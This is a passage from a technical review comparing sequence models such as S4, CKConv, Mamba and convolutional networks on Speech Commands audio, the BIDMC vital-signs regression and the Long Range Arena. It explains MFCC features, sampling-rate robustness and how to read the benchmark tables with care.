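The published length of 161 implies padding of half a window, 100 samples, at each end:

(16,200 − 200) / 100 + 1 = 161

A Fourier transform then measures how strongly each frequency is present in the frame. With x[n] for the samples and w[n] for the window,

X[k] = Σ w[n] x[n] e^(−2πikn/200), summed over n = 0 to 199

The values of k from 0 to 100 give 101 frequencies, from 0 to 8,000 Hz in steps of 80 Hz. The other values of k repeat them, because the samples are real numbers. The computation keeps only the power |X[k]|², the squared magnitude of each complex number.

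Next, a bank of triangular filters adds up the power in overlapping frequency bands. The bands are equally wide on the mel scale, which follows human hearing in giving more room to low frequencies. A common formula is

m = 2595 log₁₀(1 + f/700)

where f is the frequency in hertz. Going from 200 to 300 Hz covers about 119 mels, while going from 5,000 to 5,100 Hz covers only about 20. Kidger and colleagues used 128 filters, more than the 101 frequencies available. If the filters span the whole range from 0 to 8,000 Hz, the lowest is less than 30 Hz wide. Several low filters then fall entirely between two computed frequencies and output zero for every recording.

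The fourth stage takes the logarithm of each filter's output Eⱼ, which turns multiplication into addition. If the speaker's voice doubles in amplitude, the power in every band quadruples, and every logarithm rises by the same amount, about 1.39.

Finally, a cosine transform describes the shape of the 128 logarithms across the frequency range:

c_q = Σ log(Eⱼ) cos(πq(j − ½)/128), summed over j = 1 to 128

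The coefficient c₀ measures the overall level, c₁ measures the balance between low and high frequencies, and coefficients with larger q measure finer ripples. The extra loudness from the previous example changes only c₀, because each of the other cosines sums to zero. Kidger and colleagues kept the first 20 coefficients, c₀ to c₁₉.

| Stage | Numbers per frame | Information lost |
|---|---|---|
| Framing and window | 200 | Almost none, since frames overlap |
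| Fourier transform and power | 101 | Phase |
| Mel filters | 128 | Fine detail at high frequencies |
| Logarithm | 128 | None |
| Cosine transform, cut to 20 | 20 | Fine ripples across frequency |

The result has 161 steps of 20 values, or 3,220 numbers in total. The number of steps falls by a factor of 99, but the amount of data falls only by a factor of five, because each step holds 20 values instead of one.

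### What the model no longer has to do

Phase describes where each wave is in its cycle, and discarding it removes most of the timing information within a frame. For example, a single click has the same mix of frequencies wherever it falls in the 12.5-millisecond frame, apart from scaling by the window. Dropping the higher coefficients also removes much of the information about the voice's pitch. These losses do little harm when recognizing English words, which depends mainly on the broad shape of the spectrum and how it changes over time.

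Computing MFCCs also does some of the processing that a model of raw samples would have to learn. A voice at 100 Hz repeats every 160 samples, so recognizing a vowel from the waveform means combining samples at least that far apart. The Fourier transform does this within each frame. The model still has to combine the sounds into a word, but over much shorter distances. The beginning and end of a half-second word are 8,000 samples apart in the recording but only 80 steps apart in the MFCCs.

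An SSM's state can therefore fade about 100 times faster per step and still hold as much of the first input at the end of the sequence. A Transformer only has to compare about 26,000 pairs of steps per layer.

Romero and colleagues found some evidence of how much easier MFCCs make the task. They tried four nonlinear functions in the small network that generates CKConv's kernels. Accuracy ranged from 93.4% to 95.3% with MFCCs as input, and from 38.7% to 71.7% with raw samples. The type of function limits which long kernels the network can produce, but this hardly mattered with MFCCs. The range may be narrower partly because there was less room for improvement above 95%.

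Some memory is still necessary. *Trainability, Expressivity and Interpretability in Gated Neural ODEs* (2023) reused Kidger and colleagues' preprocessing to train continuous-time recurrent networks. Such a network's time constant is roughly how long a unit's value takes to fade. With the time constant set to 6 milliseconds, about the time between frames, an ungated network scored around chance.

### The scores on SC10

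The table lists the published MFCC scores on the ten-word task. Gu and colleagues ran some of the baselines and took the other baseline scores from *Combining Recurrent, Convolutional, and Continuous-time Models with Linear State-Space Layers* (2021), which introduced LSSL. The score for SGConv, a later model with long convolution kernels, comes from *What Makes Convolutional Models Great on Long Sequence Modeling?* (2022).

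| Model | Design | Accuracy with MFCCs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ODE-RNN | Recurrent, continuous-time | 65.9 |
| Performer | Approximate attention | 80.85 |
| ExpRNN | Recurrent | 82.13 |
| LipschitzRNN | Recurrent, continuous-time | 88.38 |
| Neural CDE (often listed as NRDE) | Continuous-time | 89.8 |
| UnICORNN | Recurrent | 90.64 |
| Transformer | Attention | 90.75 |
| LSSL | SSM | 93.58 |
| S4 | SSM | 93.96 |
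| SGConv | Long convolution | 94.91 |
| CKConv | Long convolution | 95.3 |

The LSSL paper put Neural CDEs and a later variant, neural rough differential equations (NRDEs), in one column labelled "N(C/R)DE". Gu and colleagues then listed the 89.8% under NRDE alone, although it matches Kidger and colleagues' result for the Neural CDE. The ODE-RNN's 65.9% is an average that includes failed runs. Romero and colleagues list 93.2% for the same model and 88.5% for the Neural CDE, which puts the ODE-RNN ahead instead of behind. Kidger and colleagues found enough variation between runs that the ODE-RNN could have produced either 65.9% or 93.2%, but neither is a good estimate of what the design can do.

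The top scores differ modestly. The test set has 5,247 clips, so an accuracy of 94% has a standard error of about a third of a percentage point from the choice of clips alone. S4 classified 20 more clips correctly than LSSL, and CKConv classified about 70 more than S4. CKConv's lead is harder to explain by chance, but its score and S4's come from different papers with different training set-ups.

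The Transformer was within about five points of the best model, far closer than on sCIFAR, although Gu and colleagues tried only eight combinations of depth, dropout and learning rate for it. Ordinary attention was computationally feasible on 161 steps and worked reasonably well. The designs differed much more when they took the raw waveform as input, where S4 scored higher than any model in this table.

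### Keyword-spotting systems on similar features

Engineers working on keyword spotting still use Warden's tasks, and their scores better show how well models can do with MFCCs. *Keyword Mamba* (Ding, Dong and Mao, August 2025) tests Mamba, the SSM with input-dependent memory, on 40 MFCCs per frame. The frames are 30 milliseconds long and start every 10 milliseconds, so each recording becomes 98 steps and 3,920 numbers. The table shows the paper's results and the earlier scores it collects, in percent.

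| Model | Design | Parameters | Version 2, 12 classes | Version 2, 35 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Att-RNN | Recurrent with attention | 0.20 million | 96.9 | 93.9 |
| MatchboxNet | Convolution | 0.09 million | 97.21 | 97.46 |
| BC-ResNet-8 | Convolution | 0.32 million | 98.7 | 97.65 |
| KWT-3 | Transformer | 5.4 million | 98.56 | 97.69 |
| Keyword Mamba | SSM | 3.4 million | 98.79 | 97.86 |
| Keyword Mamba, hybrid | Transformer with Mamba replacing attention | 5.2 million | 98.91 | 97.89 |

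On the 35-word task, models using convolutions, attention and an SSM score within about a quarter of a percentage point of each other. The hybrid correctly classifies 26 more of the 11,005 test clips than BC-ResNet-8, a network one sixteenth its size. These scores give little support to Ding and colleagues' claim that their results are evidence of Mamba's ability to model long-range dependencies, because the sequences have only 98 steps and the differences are so small.

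One of their own tests gives unclear support for it. When they replaced the bidirectional Mamba layers with causal ones, accuracy on the 12-class task of version 1 fell from 98.01% to 78.29%, which they attribute to missing context. But the standard model takes its answer from an extra step inserted in the middle of the sequence. If they left that step there, the causal model's answer could draw on only the first half of the recording. Moving the step to the end would show how much of the drop comes from causality itself.

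All of these systems except Att-RNN do better with 35 words than any model in the SC10 table does with ten. The tasks differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but some explanations for the gap are unlikely. Choosing among ten words should be easier than choosing among 35, and SC10 has no "unknown" class. Both tasks have about 2,400 training clips per word on average. A random split would, if anything, make SC10 easier.

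Differences in the feature settings and training are a more likely cause. Ding and colleagues used twice as many coefficients and longer frames, which separate nearby frequencies better. During training they also shifted the recordings in time, changed their speed, added background noise and masked parts of the input. The best SC10 score of 95.3% was therefore probably well short of what MFCC features permit, and a higher score on raw samples does not show that the features discard something essential.

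High test accuracy on Warden's clips also does not show how well a system handles new recordings. In Warden's early comparison of the two versions, a simple convolutional network trained on version 1 scored 85.4% on the version 1 test set and 82.7% on the version 2 test set. Training on version 2 raised these scores to 89.7% and 88.2%, so more varied training data helped on both.

In *Google Speech Commands benchmarks tests with new dataset extension*, Kucharski (July 2026) reran four published keyword-spotting frameworks on the original data and on 3,710 new recordings of 106 non-native English speakers at Wrocław University of Science and Technology. Most of the architectures also performed well on the new recordings. The Keyword Transformer, the family that includes KWT-3, was the most robust and made no errors under some conditions, while classical fully connected networks became much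 less accurate. The test covers unfamiliar voices and accents, but Kucharski recorded them under controlled acoustic conditions, whereas Warden had deliberately avoided studio sound. The results are therefore less informative about noisy rooms and poor microphones, which a keyword detector on a phone also has to handle.

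## Spoken words as raw waveforms

Romero and colleagues also ran the ten-word task without the MFCC step. They used the same 34,975 clips, but each input was the raw recording, with 16,000 steps of one value instead of 161 steps of 20 values. CKConv's accuracy fell from 95.3% to 71.7%. They still took this as a sign that the model handles very long dependencies, because the continuous-time models they compared it with scored about 10%, which is chance level.

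Those other models had little time to learn. A Neural CDE of the same size ran 228 times slower than CKConv and needed 17 hours for one pass through the training data. Matching CKConv's roughly 300 passes would have taken more than 212 days, so Romero and colleagues gave every model the same computing time, which allowed the other models only a single pass. The 10% result therefore reflects how slow these models are on long inputs rather than what they could learn with enough time.

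CKConv has a clear advantage in size at this length. The whole model has about 100,000 parameters, whereas Romero and colleagues calculate that an equivalent network with a separate weight for each of the 16,000 distances would have 46.7 million.

However, sequence length may not have been the main reason CKConv scored only 72%. Romero and colleagues also trained and tested the model at lower sampling rates. It scored 72.1% at half the original rate, 69.5% at a quarter and 66.4% at an eighth, where a recording has only 2,000 steps. If length had been the main obstacle, shorter sequences should have helped, unless the loss of high frequencies cancelled the benefit. In another experiment, the model still scored 57.5% with 70% of the samples missing.

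### Raw scores on SC10

Gu and colleagues used the same task in the S4 paper as a real-world test of long-range dependencies. The table shows percent accuracy on the raw recordings and adds a later score for SGConv.

| Model | Design | Accuracy on raw SC10 |
|---|---|---|
| ExpRNN | Recurrent | 11.6 |
| NRDE | Continuous-time | 16.49 |
| Performer | Approximate attention | 30.77 |
| CKConv | Long convolution | 71.66 |
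| WaveGAN discriminator, modified | Convolution | 96.25 |
| SGConv | Long convolution | 97.52 |
| S4 | SSM | 98.32 |

Several models from the MFCC comparison are missing from the raw-waveform results. An ordinary Transformer needed too much memory, and LipschitzRNN would have taken a day for each pass through the data. Gu and colleagues describe all the recurrent and Transformer baselines as failing to learn. However, Performer's 30.8% accuracy is three times chance and came from a single training configuration.

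The strongest baseline is the discriminator from WaveGAN, a system that generates speech. It is a convolutional network that learns to tell real recordings from generated ones. The original version classified words poorly, so Gu and colleagues modified it. The final version shortens the sequence between layers, depends on batch normalization and ends in a fully connected layer that accepts only one input length. It has 26.3 million parameters, almost 90 times as many as S4. On the 5,247 test clips, the discriminator makes about 197 errors and S4 makes about 88.

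### Raw samples against hand-made features

Gu and colleagues concluded that a strong long-range model can do better with raw audio than with hand-made features. Their best evidence is that S4's accuracy rose from 93.96% with MFCCs to 98.32% with raw samples, which cut the number of errors from about 317 to 88. SGConv's developers later reran S4 from its released code and found a similar gap, with 92.05% and 97.98%. SGConv gained 2.6 points from raw samples, but CKConv lost almost 24, so the advantage depends on the model.

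MFCCs are computed from the waveform, so a model given the waveform could in principle do at least as well as one given MFCCs. To do better, it has to learn a better description of the sound from a few thousand examples per word. S4 apparently learned a better one than the 20 coefficients used in this set-up, but its two training runs also differed. The raw-waveform model had six layers instead of four, and trained for up to 150 passes in batches of 20, compared with 50 passes in batches of 100 for the MFCC model, which amounts to up to about 15 times as many weight updates.

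The conclusion doesn't extend to hand-made features in general. *Elastic Spectral State Space Models for Train-Once Budgeted Inference* (2026) uses the same ten words, but its models take 100 frames of 40 log-mel values, the output of the MFCC computation just before the cosine transform. Its main model scored 97.40%, and a Conformer, which combines attention with convolution, scored about 97.7%, so most of S4's lead over features disappears. These models also used the official split, which keeps test speakers out of the training set, and the split behind S4's 98.32% probably doesn't. However, these models have about 10 million parameters each.

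With 35 words, the order reverses, and S4 on raw samples falls behind a network that receives good features. BC-ResNet-8, the small convolutional keyword spotter in Ding and colleagues' comparison, reached 97.65% accuracy with 0.32 million parameters. S4 is almost exactly the same size and scores 96.08%, which means it makes about two thirds more errors, though differences in training may account for some of the gap.

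### The move to 35 words

Gu and colleagues later added a note to the S4 paper asking readers not to cite its speech table. They had moved to all 35 words so that researchers would not be split between two versions of the same dataset. They asked readers to use the results in the S4D paper instead, which also has much stronger baselines.

In that paper, Gu and colleagues write that they knew of no set of strong baselines for raw waveforms on the full dataset, so they trained four convolutional networks. Three are one-dimensional versions of well-known image classifiers, which other researchers had adapted to diagnose heart conditions from electrocardiograms. The fourth, ConvNet, is a generic design that Gu and colleagues tuned for strong performance.

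The table combines their results with those of four later models. S5 replaces S4's many one-input SSMs with a single larger one that takes all features at once. In Liquid-S4, the state update also depends on the input. Solozabal and colleagues proposed S4D-DFouT, a way of initializing S4D, in August 2025. The last column shows accuracy on recordings at half the sampling rate, without retraining.

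| Model | Parameters | 16 kHz (%) | 8 kHz, no retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionNet | 481,000 | 61.24 | 5.18 |
| ResNet-18 | 216,000 | 77.86 | 8.74 |
| XResNet-50 | 904,000 | 83.01 | 7.72 |
| ConvNet | 26.2 million | 95.51 | 7.26 |
| S4-FouT | 307,000 | 95.27 | 91.59 |
| S4D-DFouT | Not listed | 96.07 | 93.85 |
| S4 | 307,000 | 96.08 | 91.32 |
| S4D-Inv | 306,000 | 96.18 | 91.80 |
| S4D-Lin | 306,000 | 96.25 | 91.58 |
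| SGConv | Not listed | 96.42 | 94.29 |
| S5 | 280,000 | 96.52 | 94.53 |
| Liquid-S4 | 224,000 | 96.78 | 90.00 |

At 16 kHz, the scores of the four convolutional networks span 34 points, and the best of them is within 0.6 points of S4. Comparing only the three networks from heart-signal work would have suggested that convolutions fail at this task. The SSMs and SGConv all score within 1.5 points of each other. With about 11,000 test clips, a score near 96% has a standard error of almost 0.2 points from the choice of clips alone, so the order near the top is uncertain.

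Later work has changed the 16 kHz score very little. Solozabal and colleagues spread the frequencies in S4D's kernels evenly over the whole range, and the model did no better than S4. When they chose the frequencies at random, accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, to 95.43%.

Several 2026 papers use the same recordings for other purposes. *MAEB* (2026), a benchmark for models that turn audio into general-purpose numerical summaries, includes Speech Commands as a zero-shot task, with no training on its labelled clips. The best family of models scored above 96%. Large pretrained audio models can therefore match the raw SC35 scores without training on the task, so SC35 is useful mainly for comparing small models trained from scratch.

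### A convolutional network without a global kernel

ConvNet is the most informative baseline because it comes close to S4 even though its kernels are much shorter than the input. It has four stages of three convolutions each, all with kernels of width 25. Each stage ends by averaging groups of four neighbouring steps, so a kernel in the next stage covers four times as much sound. Gu and colleagues pad the recordings from 16,000 to 16,384 samples so that the length divides evenly. The receptive fields in this table are calculated from this design.

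| Stage | Steps | Features per step | Samples from one step to the next | Receptive field at the end of the stage, before averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,384 | 64 | 1 | 73 samples |
| 2 | 4,096 | 128 | 4 | 364 samples |
| 3 | 1,024 | 256 | 16 | 1,528 samples |
| 4 | 256 | 512 | 64 | 6,184 samples |

Each convolution in the last stage extends the receptive field by 24 steps of 64 samples, or 1,536 samples. After all twelve convolutions, one position covers 6,184 samples, about 0.39 seconds. No single feature depends on the whole recording until the network combines these positions into one answer.

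The 95.5% result is therefore good evidence that the task doesn't need a global kernel, since short kernels with repeated averaging get within one percentage point of models whose kernels span all 16,000 samples. It is weaker evidence about how short the dependency range is, because a receptive field of 0.39 seconds covers most of a short spoken word, and Gu and colleagues did not report results for versions of ConvNet with smaller receptive fields.

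ConvNet has 85 times as many parameters as S4, but most of them have little to do with distance in the sequence. The three convolutions in the last stage hold about 19.7 million of the 26.2 million parameters, because each has a separate weight for every pair of its 512 features at each of 25 offsets. S4 gives each feature its own kernel and mixes the features in a separate step, which requires far fewer weights.

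### Testing at half the sampling rate

The differences between the designs are by far the largest in the 8 kHz column. Gu and colleagues trained every model at 16 kHz and then tested it on recordings with half as many samples per second, which is called zero-shot resampling. S4 lost about five percentage points, while the convolutional networks fell to between 5% and 9%, not far above the 2.9% expected from guessing.

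SSMs cope because their kernels are functions of time. S4 starts from an equation in continuous time and converts it into a step-by-step recurrence, using a step size Δ for the time between samples. In a diagonal SSM, a component with decay rate α and frequency ω has this multiplier per step:

exp(−αΔ + iωΔ)

At half the sampling rate, twice as much time passes between samples, so the experimenter doubles Δ. Suppose a component keeps 99.9% of its value at each step and completes a cycle in 32 steps, which is 500 Hz at 16 kHz. After the change, it keeps 99.8% per step and completes a cycle in 16 steps, which is still 500 Hz at 8 kHz, and it fades at the same rate per second. Doubling Δ also roughly doubles the weight of each input, which compensates for having half as many inputs. CKConv can do the same by computing its kernel at more widely spaced points and rescaling the result.

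An ordinary convolution has fixed weights and no step size to change, so a filter that responds to a cycle of 16 samples detects 1,000 Hz at the original sampling rate and 500 Hz at the lower one. The network's input is therefore equivalent to the recording played at twice the speed, with every frequency doubled and the word lasting half as many steps.

The comparison omits a simple remedy, which is to interpolate the 8 kHz recording back to 16,000 samples before giving it to the network. This would not restore the lost high frequencies, but it would put the remaining ones back where the filters were trained to detect them. The low scores show that these networks have no built-in adjustment for the sampling rate, though they might still be usable on 8 kHz audio after ordinary preprocessing.

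The way Gu and colleagues made the 8 kHz recordings adds a second difficulty. They used naive decimation, which keeps every second sample and discards the rest. A signal with 8,000 samples per second can represent frequencies only up to 4,000 Hz. Higher ones don't vanish but reappear as lower ones, an effect called aliasing. For a 5,000 Hz tone, sample n is

cos(2π × 5000n/8000) = cos(2πn − 2π × 3000n/8000) = cos(2π × 3000n/8000)

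which is identical to a 3,000 Hz tone. In the same way, 7,000 Hz becomes 1,000 Hz. The hiss of an "s", as in "six" or "yes", has much of its energy above 4,000 Hz, so decimation moves it into the range that distinguishes vowels.

The usual precaution is to first remove everything above 4,000 Hz with an anti-aliasing filter. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) does this to make 16, 8 and 4 kHz versions of Speech Commands recordings, although its models predict the next stretch of sound rather than classify words. Filtering might not help the SSMs, however. Solozabal and colleagues point out that an SSM's own frequencies also alias if they are too high for the step size. With Δ doubled, a component tuned to 5,000 Hz becomes indistinguishable from one tuned to 3,000 Hz. It still responds to the original 5,000 Hz sound, which decimation has moved to 3,000 Hz, but it also responds to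 real sound at 3,000 Hz.

In Romero and colleagues' experiments, CKConv scored 72.1% when they trained and tested it at half the sampling rate, but only 66.0% when they trained it at the full rate and tested it at half. The half-rate recordings held enough information for the model's usual accuracy, so the drop came from changing the rate between training and testing.

Testing at half the sampling rate doesn't measure memory. Halving the rate leaves the same amount of time between the parts of a word but halves the number of steps, so if anything a model has to carry information over fewer updates. A memory problem therefore wouldn't explain why ConvNet falls from 95.5% to 7.3%. The scores also show little connection between accuracy at the full rate and robustness to the change. Liquid-S4 has the highest accuracy at 16 kHz but the lowest of the SSMs at 8 kHz. On SC10, Performer scored 30.77%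 at the full rate and 30.68% at half, so the change barely affected it even though it had learned little.

The 2025 initialization, S4D-DFouT, raised the 8 kHz score to 93.85%, about two points above the other S4D versions but still below S5 and SGConv. In earlier versions of S4D, Δ controls both how fast a component fades and how fast it oscillates, so a poor choice affects both. S4D-DFouT sets them separately. Another version, which assigned neighbouring frequencies to the same SSM, scored 95.31% at 16 kHz, but Solozabal and colleagues list its 8 kHz score as 0.07%, which is far below chance and may be a misprint.

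### Causal models and poorly set timescales

The SSM scores in the table come from bidirectional models. In the S4D paper, Gu and colleagues also tested causal versions, because generating speech requires a model that uses only past samples. S4 scored 93.60% as a causal model and 96.08% as a bidirectional one. The other four variants they tested scored between 2.3 and 3.5 points higher as bidirectional models.

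This difference is larger than the whole range between S4-FouT and Liquid-S4. The bidirectional layer uses a second kernel that runs backwards through the recording, so a position near the start of a word can also draw on how the word ends. The difference therefore doesn't mean that the bidirectional models remember more. When the whole clip is available before the model classifies it, as it is here, a causal restriction only removes useful context. Comparing a causal SSM with a bidirectional network would therefore measure the effect of this restriction as well as that of the design.

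Gu and colleagues tested how much the state matrices A and B matter by either training them with the rest of the model or freezing them at their initial values. They used smaller models for this test, with about 100,000 parameters. The speech models were causal and the sCIFAR models were bidirectional. The table shows the best validation accuracy in percent.

| Initialization | sCIFAR, frozen | sCIFAR, trained | SC35, frozen | SC35, trained |
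|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 86.19 | 86.29 | 85.33 | 90.68 |
| S4-LegT | 86.30 | 86.12 | 57.35 | 90.42 |
| S4-FouT | 86.05 | 85.93 | 69.57 | 90.83 |
| S4D-Inv | 84.40 | 84.59 | 76.53 | 89.69 |
| S4D-Lin | 84.96 | 85.75 | 75.58 | 89.56 |

Freezing A and B made almost no difference on photographs but lowered accuracy on speech by 5 to 33 points. Gu and colleagues suspect that the initial step sizes were wrong for recordings of this length, so that the models started without access to the whole sequence and training A and B helped to correct this. As evidence, they note that accuracy fell most for S4-LegT and S4-FouT, which summarize only a limited window of recent input.

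The numbers in their example code fit this explanation. It draws Δ from the range 0.001 to 0.1, and each S4D component fades as exp(−kΔ/2) over k steps. Even with the smallest Δ, the share that remains after a full sequence is

- about 60% after the 1,024 steps of a photograph
- about 14% after 4,000 steps
- about 0.03% after the 16,000 steps of a recording

Solozabal and colleagues showed the effect of Δ more directly with a synthetic memory task. A single SSM had to reproduce a 4,000-step noise signal with a delay of 1,000 steps. They turned off the fading so that only the frequencies mattered. The slowest wave in S4D-Lin's kernel repeats every 2/Δ steps. With Δ = 0.002, that is exactly 1,000 steps, and the model could learn the delay. With Δ = 0.003, the wave repeats after 667 steps, and the kernel could no longer form a single peak at the right distance. By the same formula, a delay of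 16,000 steps would need Δ = 0.000125, one eighth of the smallest value in the example code's range.

Frequencies also matter on speech, so timescales may not explain all of the accuracy lost by freezing the matrices. When Gu and colleagues initialized S4D-Inv with frequencies 100 times too high, accuracy fell by 52 points on speech but only 8 on sCIFAR, even though the matrices were trainable. A version of S4D that could only fade, not oscillate, lost 10 points on speech. Training A may therefore help partly by tuning the kernels to the frequencies of voices. Freezing the matrices again with a wider range of step sizes would help separate the two explanations.

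### Vital signs from 4,000 samples

The BIDMC dataset is a second test on raw signals, in which models predict a number instead of a class. Each input is a 32-second recording with 4,000 steps, containing an electrocardiogram, which measures the heart's electrical activity, and a photoplethysmogram, which measures the pulse with light. Separate models predict the patient's heart rate, breathing rate and blood oxygen saturation from these signals.

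The usual score is the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, and lower is better. The table gives results that Gu and colleagues collected in the S4D paper. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and ridge regression, a form of linear regression, are not sequence models.

| Model | Heart rate (beats per minute) | Breathing rate (breaths per minute) | Blood oxygen (percentage points) |
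|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 0.332 | 0.247 | 0.090 |
| S4D-Lin | 0.379 | 0.226 | 0.114 |
| UnICORNN | 1.39 | 1.06 | 0.869 |
| CKConv | 2.05 | 1.214 | 1.051 |
| NRDE | 2.97 | 1.49 | 1.29 |
| XGBoost | 4.72 | 1.67 | 1.52 |
| LSTM | 10.7 | 2.28 | Not listed |
| Transformer | 12.2 | 2.61 | 3.02 |
| Ridge regression | 17.3 | 3.86 | 4.16 |

The gaps look enormous. S4's error on heart rate is about a quarter of UnICORNN's and less than a thirtieth of the Transformer's. How much they matter depends on how widely heart rates vary between recordings. The measure R² takes this into account:

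R² = 1 − RMSE² / variance of the true values

R² is 0 for a model that always predicts the average and 1 for a perfect model. If the true heart rates had a standard deviation of 15 beats per minute, S4 would have an R² of 0.9995, UnICORNN 0.991, CKConv 0.981 and NRDE 0.961. All four would be close to 1, and S4 would lead UnICORNN by less than 0.01. The LSTM and the Transformer would be far behind, at about 0.49 and 0.34.

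RMSE is the better measure for someone who needs a heart rate correct to within one beat, and S4 has a real advantage on it. That advantage doesn't show that the other models lack long memory. At 125 samples per second, a heart beating 75 times a minute beats once every 100 steps, and a person breathing 15 times a minute takes one breath every 500. A model can measure these short cycles locally and average over the recording for a more precise estimate. XGBoost has no mechanism for carrying information along a sequence, yet its error on heart rate is less than half that of the LSTM or the Transformer. Those two models probably did poorly more because of how they trained on this data than because of the distances involved.

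The SSMs also depended less on their initial settings here than they did on speech. Freezing A and B barely changed the error on blood oxygen. In Solozabal and colleagues' experiments, S4D with random frequencies had lower errors on breathing rate and blood oxygen than any S4D version with designed frequencies, but it had a higher error on heart rate than most of them.

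## The Long Range Arena

Most of the SSMs tested on raw speech also have published scores on the Long Range Arena (LRA), which averages results from six classification tasks. Tay and colleagues built the suite to compare more efficient attention methods on the same tasks. Before then, developers often chose tests with little thought about whether they suited long-range modelling. Many also pretrained their models, which made it hard to tell how much of a good score came from the model's design.

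Tay and colleagues set six requirements. Every efficient Transformer had to be able to run the tasks. Some of these models can't generate a sequence step by step, so the tasks only require a model to read an input. The set-up had to be simple, which ruled out data augmentation and pretraining. The tasks also had to be hard for the models of the time, have long inputs, test a range of abilities and run without industrial-scale hardware.

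### The six tasks

| Task | Input | Steps | Label | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | Nested expression of operators and digits | Up to 2,000 | The result, 0 to 9 | 10% |
| Text | Film review, one byte at a time | Up to 4,000 | Positive or negative | 50% |
| Retrieval | Two scientific papers, one byte at a time | 4,000 each | Whether one cites the other | 50% |
| Image | Greyscale CIFAR-10 photograph | 1,024 | One of ten kinds of object | 10% |
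| Pathfinder | Drawing of dashed lines, 32 by 32 pixels | 1,024 | Whether a line joins two circles | 50% |
| Path-X | The same kind of drawing, 128 by 128 pixels | 16,384 | Whether a line joins two circles | 50% |

Each list in a ListOps expression starts with an operator, such as maximum, minimum, median or SUM_MOD, which keeps only the last digit of the sum. Lists can contain other lists. A very short example is

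[MAX 2 [SUM_MOD 7 6 4] [MIN 8 3 9] [MEDIAN 0 9 6] 1]

The sum of 7, 6 and 4 is 17, which is 7 modulo 10, so the first inner list gives 7, and the other two give 3 and 6. The label is the maximum of 2, 7, 3, 6 and 1, which is 7. Changing the 4 to a 5 would change the label to 8, but changing the 8 to a 5 would have no effect. The list that begins with the first operator closes only at the end of the expression, so the dependency range can be close to the full 2,000 steps. But a model can beat the 10% chance level by reading only that operator. For example, the maximum of five random digits is 8 or 9 about two thirds of the time.

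The Text task uses reviews from the film website IMDb. Tay and colleagues split the reviews into bytes, which usually correspond to single characters, to make the inputs longer and the task harder. They note that models without pretraining score in the high 80s on these reviews when given whole words, but in the mid 60s when given characters. Much of the added difficulty probably comes from having to assemble letters into words, which involves only nearby steps.

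In Retrieval, the model must compress each paper into a single vector before a small classifier compares the two vectors. The model may not use attention between the papers. The task has 8,000 steps in total, but the sequence model never has to connect steps more than 4,000 apart.

The Image task is the one compared with sCIFAR earlier. Tay and colleagues remove the colour and present the 256 brightness levels as separate symbols, so at the start of training a model has no information that level 100 is closer to level 101 than to level 5.

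A Pathfinder picture contains two small circles and several curved, dashed lines. The example is positive if one of the lines connects the circles and negative otherwise. The other lines are distractors. *LapMerge* (2026) explains that they make local cues uninformative, since a dash next to a circle looks much the same wherever its line leads.

Path-X uses the same puzzle with a sequence 16 times as long. Each pixel is 128 steps from the one below it, and circles 60 rows apart are about 7,700 steps apart. Neighbouring dashes are much closer, at most a few hundred steps apart if the gap covers two or three rows. A model with several layers could therefore follow a long line by connecting each dash to the next.

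### The first results

Tay and colleagues tested the original Transformer and ten alternatives that need less computation, including a simple baseline that attends only within separate blocks of the sequence. The table shows accuracy in percent for eight of the eleven models. The average covers five tasks, because none of the models learned Path-X.

| Model | ListOps | Text | Retrieval | Image | Pathfinder | Average |
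|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigBird | 36.05 | 64.02 | 59.29 | 40.83 | 74.87 | 55.01 |
| Transformer | 36.37 | 64.27 | 57.46 | 42.44 | 71.40 | 54.39 |
| Longformer | 35.63 | 62.85 | 56.89 | 42.22 | 69.71 | 53.46 |
| Synthesizer | 36.99 | 61.68 | 54.67 | 41.61 | 69.45 | 52.88 |
| Performer | 18.01 | 65.40 | 53.82 | 42.77 | 77.05 | 51.41 |
| Sparse Transformer | 17.07 | 63.58 | 59.59 | 44.24 | 71.71 | 51.24 |
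| Linear Transformer | 16.13 | 65.90 | 53.09 | 42.34 | 75.30 | 50.55 |
| Local attention | 15.82 | 52.98 | 53.39 | 41.46 | 66.63 | 46.06 |

All the models except local attention average between 50.6% and 55.0%, compared with 34% for guessing. The original Transformer came second, so the more efficient methods mostly saved computation without improving accuracy. On texts of 4,000 bytes, Performer trained 5.7 times as fast as the original and used about a ninth of the memory, but its overall average was three points lower. BigBird, which had the highest average, was only about 10% faster than the original. Tay and colleagues used fixed settings for all models and warned that more tuning might change the ranking.

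The low scores on Image had little to do with memory. Every model scored at least 20 points higher in training than in testing. Linformer, another of the efficient models, labelled 97.2% of the training images correctly but only 38.6% of the test images. Replacing the original Transformer's pixel input with a 3-by-3 convolution raised its test accuracy from 42.4% to 75.3%, and adding two-dimensional position information instead raised it to 61.7%. Tay and colleagues excluded both changes because they would defeat the purpose of the task, but the gains suggest that the model mainly lacked an inductive bias for images.

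No model scored above chance (50%) on Path-X. Models trained from scratch on the large images failed, and so did models that had learned Pathfinder on the small images when applied to the large ones. Tay and colleagues kept Path-X in the suite as a challenge for future models.

### From S4 to the current scores

In their updated table, Gu and colleagues report an average of 86.09% for S4, up from 80.48% in the first version of the paper. The best earlier model they list, an efficient Transformer called Luna-256, averaged 59.37%. S4 was also the first model to learn Path-X, with 96.35% in the updated table.

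Gu and colleagues count a failure on Path-X as 50%, which gives the original Transformer a six-task average of 53.66%. S4's average is 32.4 points higher. Path-X and Image each contribute 7.7 points to this lead, Retrieval contributes 5.6, and the other three tasks contribute just under four each. Much of the lead thus comes from tasks on which the Transformer had problems other than long-range dependencies.

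In 2022, MEGA raised the average to 88.21%. It combines attention with an exponential moving average, whose weights shrink with distance, giving attention a built-in preference for nearby steps. Scores have risen very little since. *Block-Biased Mamba for Long-Range Sequence Processing* (2025) collects results for many SSMs. Among those in the table below, S4D-FT, a variant of S4D, has the highest average, at 88.26%. The table also includes results from Gu and colleagues and from Solozabal and colleagues, with all scores rounded to one decimal place.

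| Model | ListOps | Text | Retrieval | Image | Pathfinder | Path-X | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 36.4 | 64.3 | 57.5 | 42.4 | 71.4 | Failed | 53.7 |
| Mamba | 38.0 | 83.0 | 72.1 | 69.8 | 69.3 | 67.3 | 66.6 |
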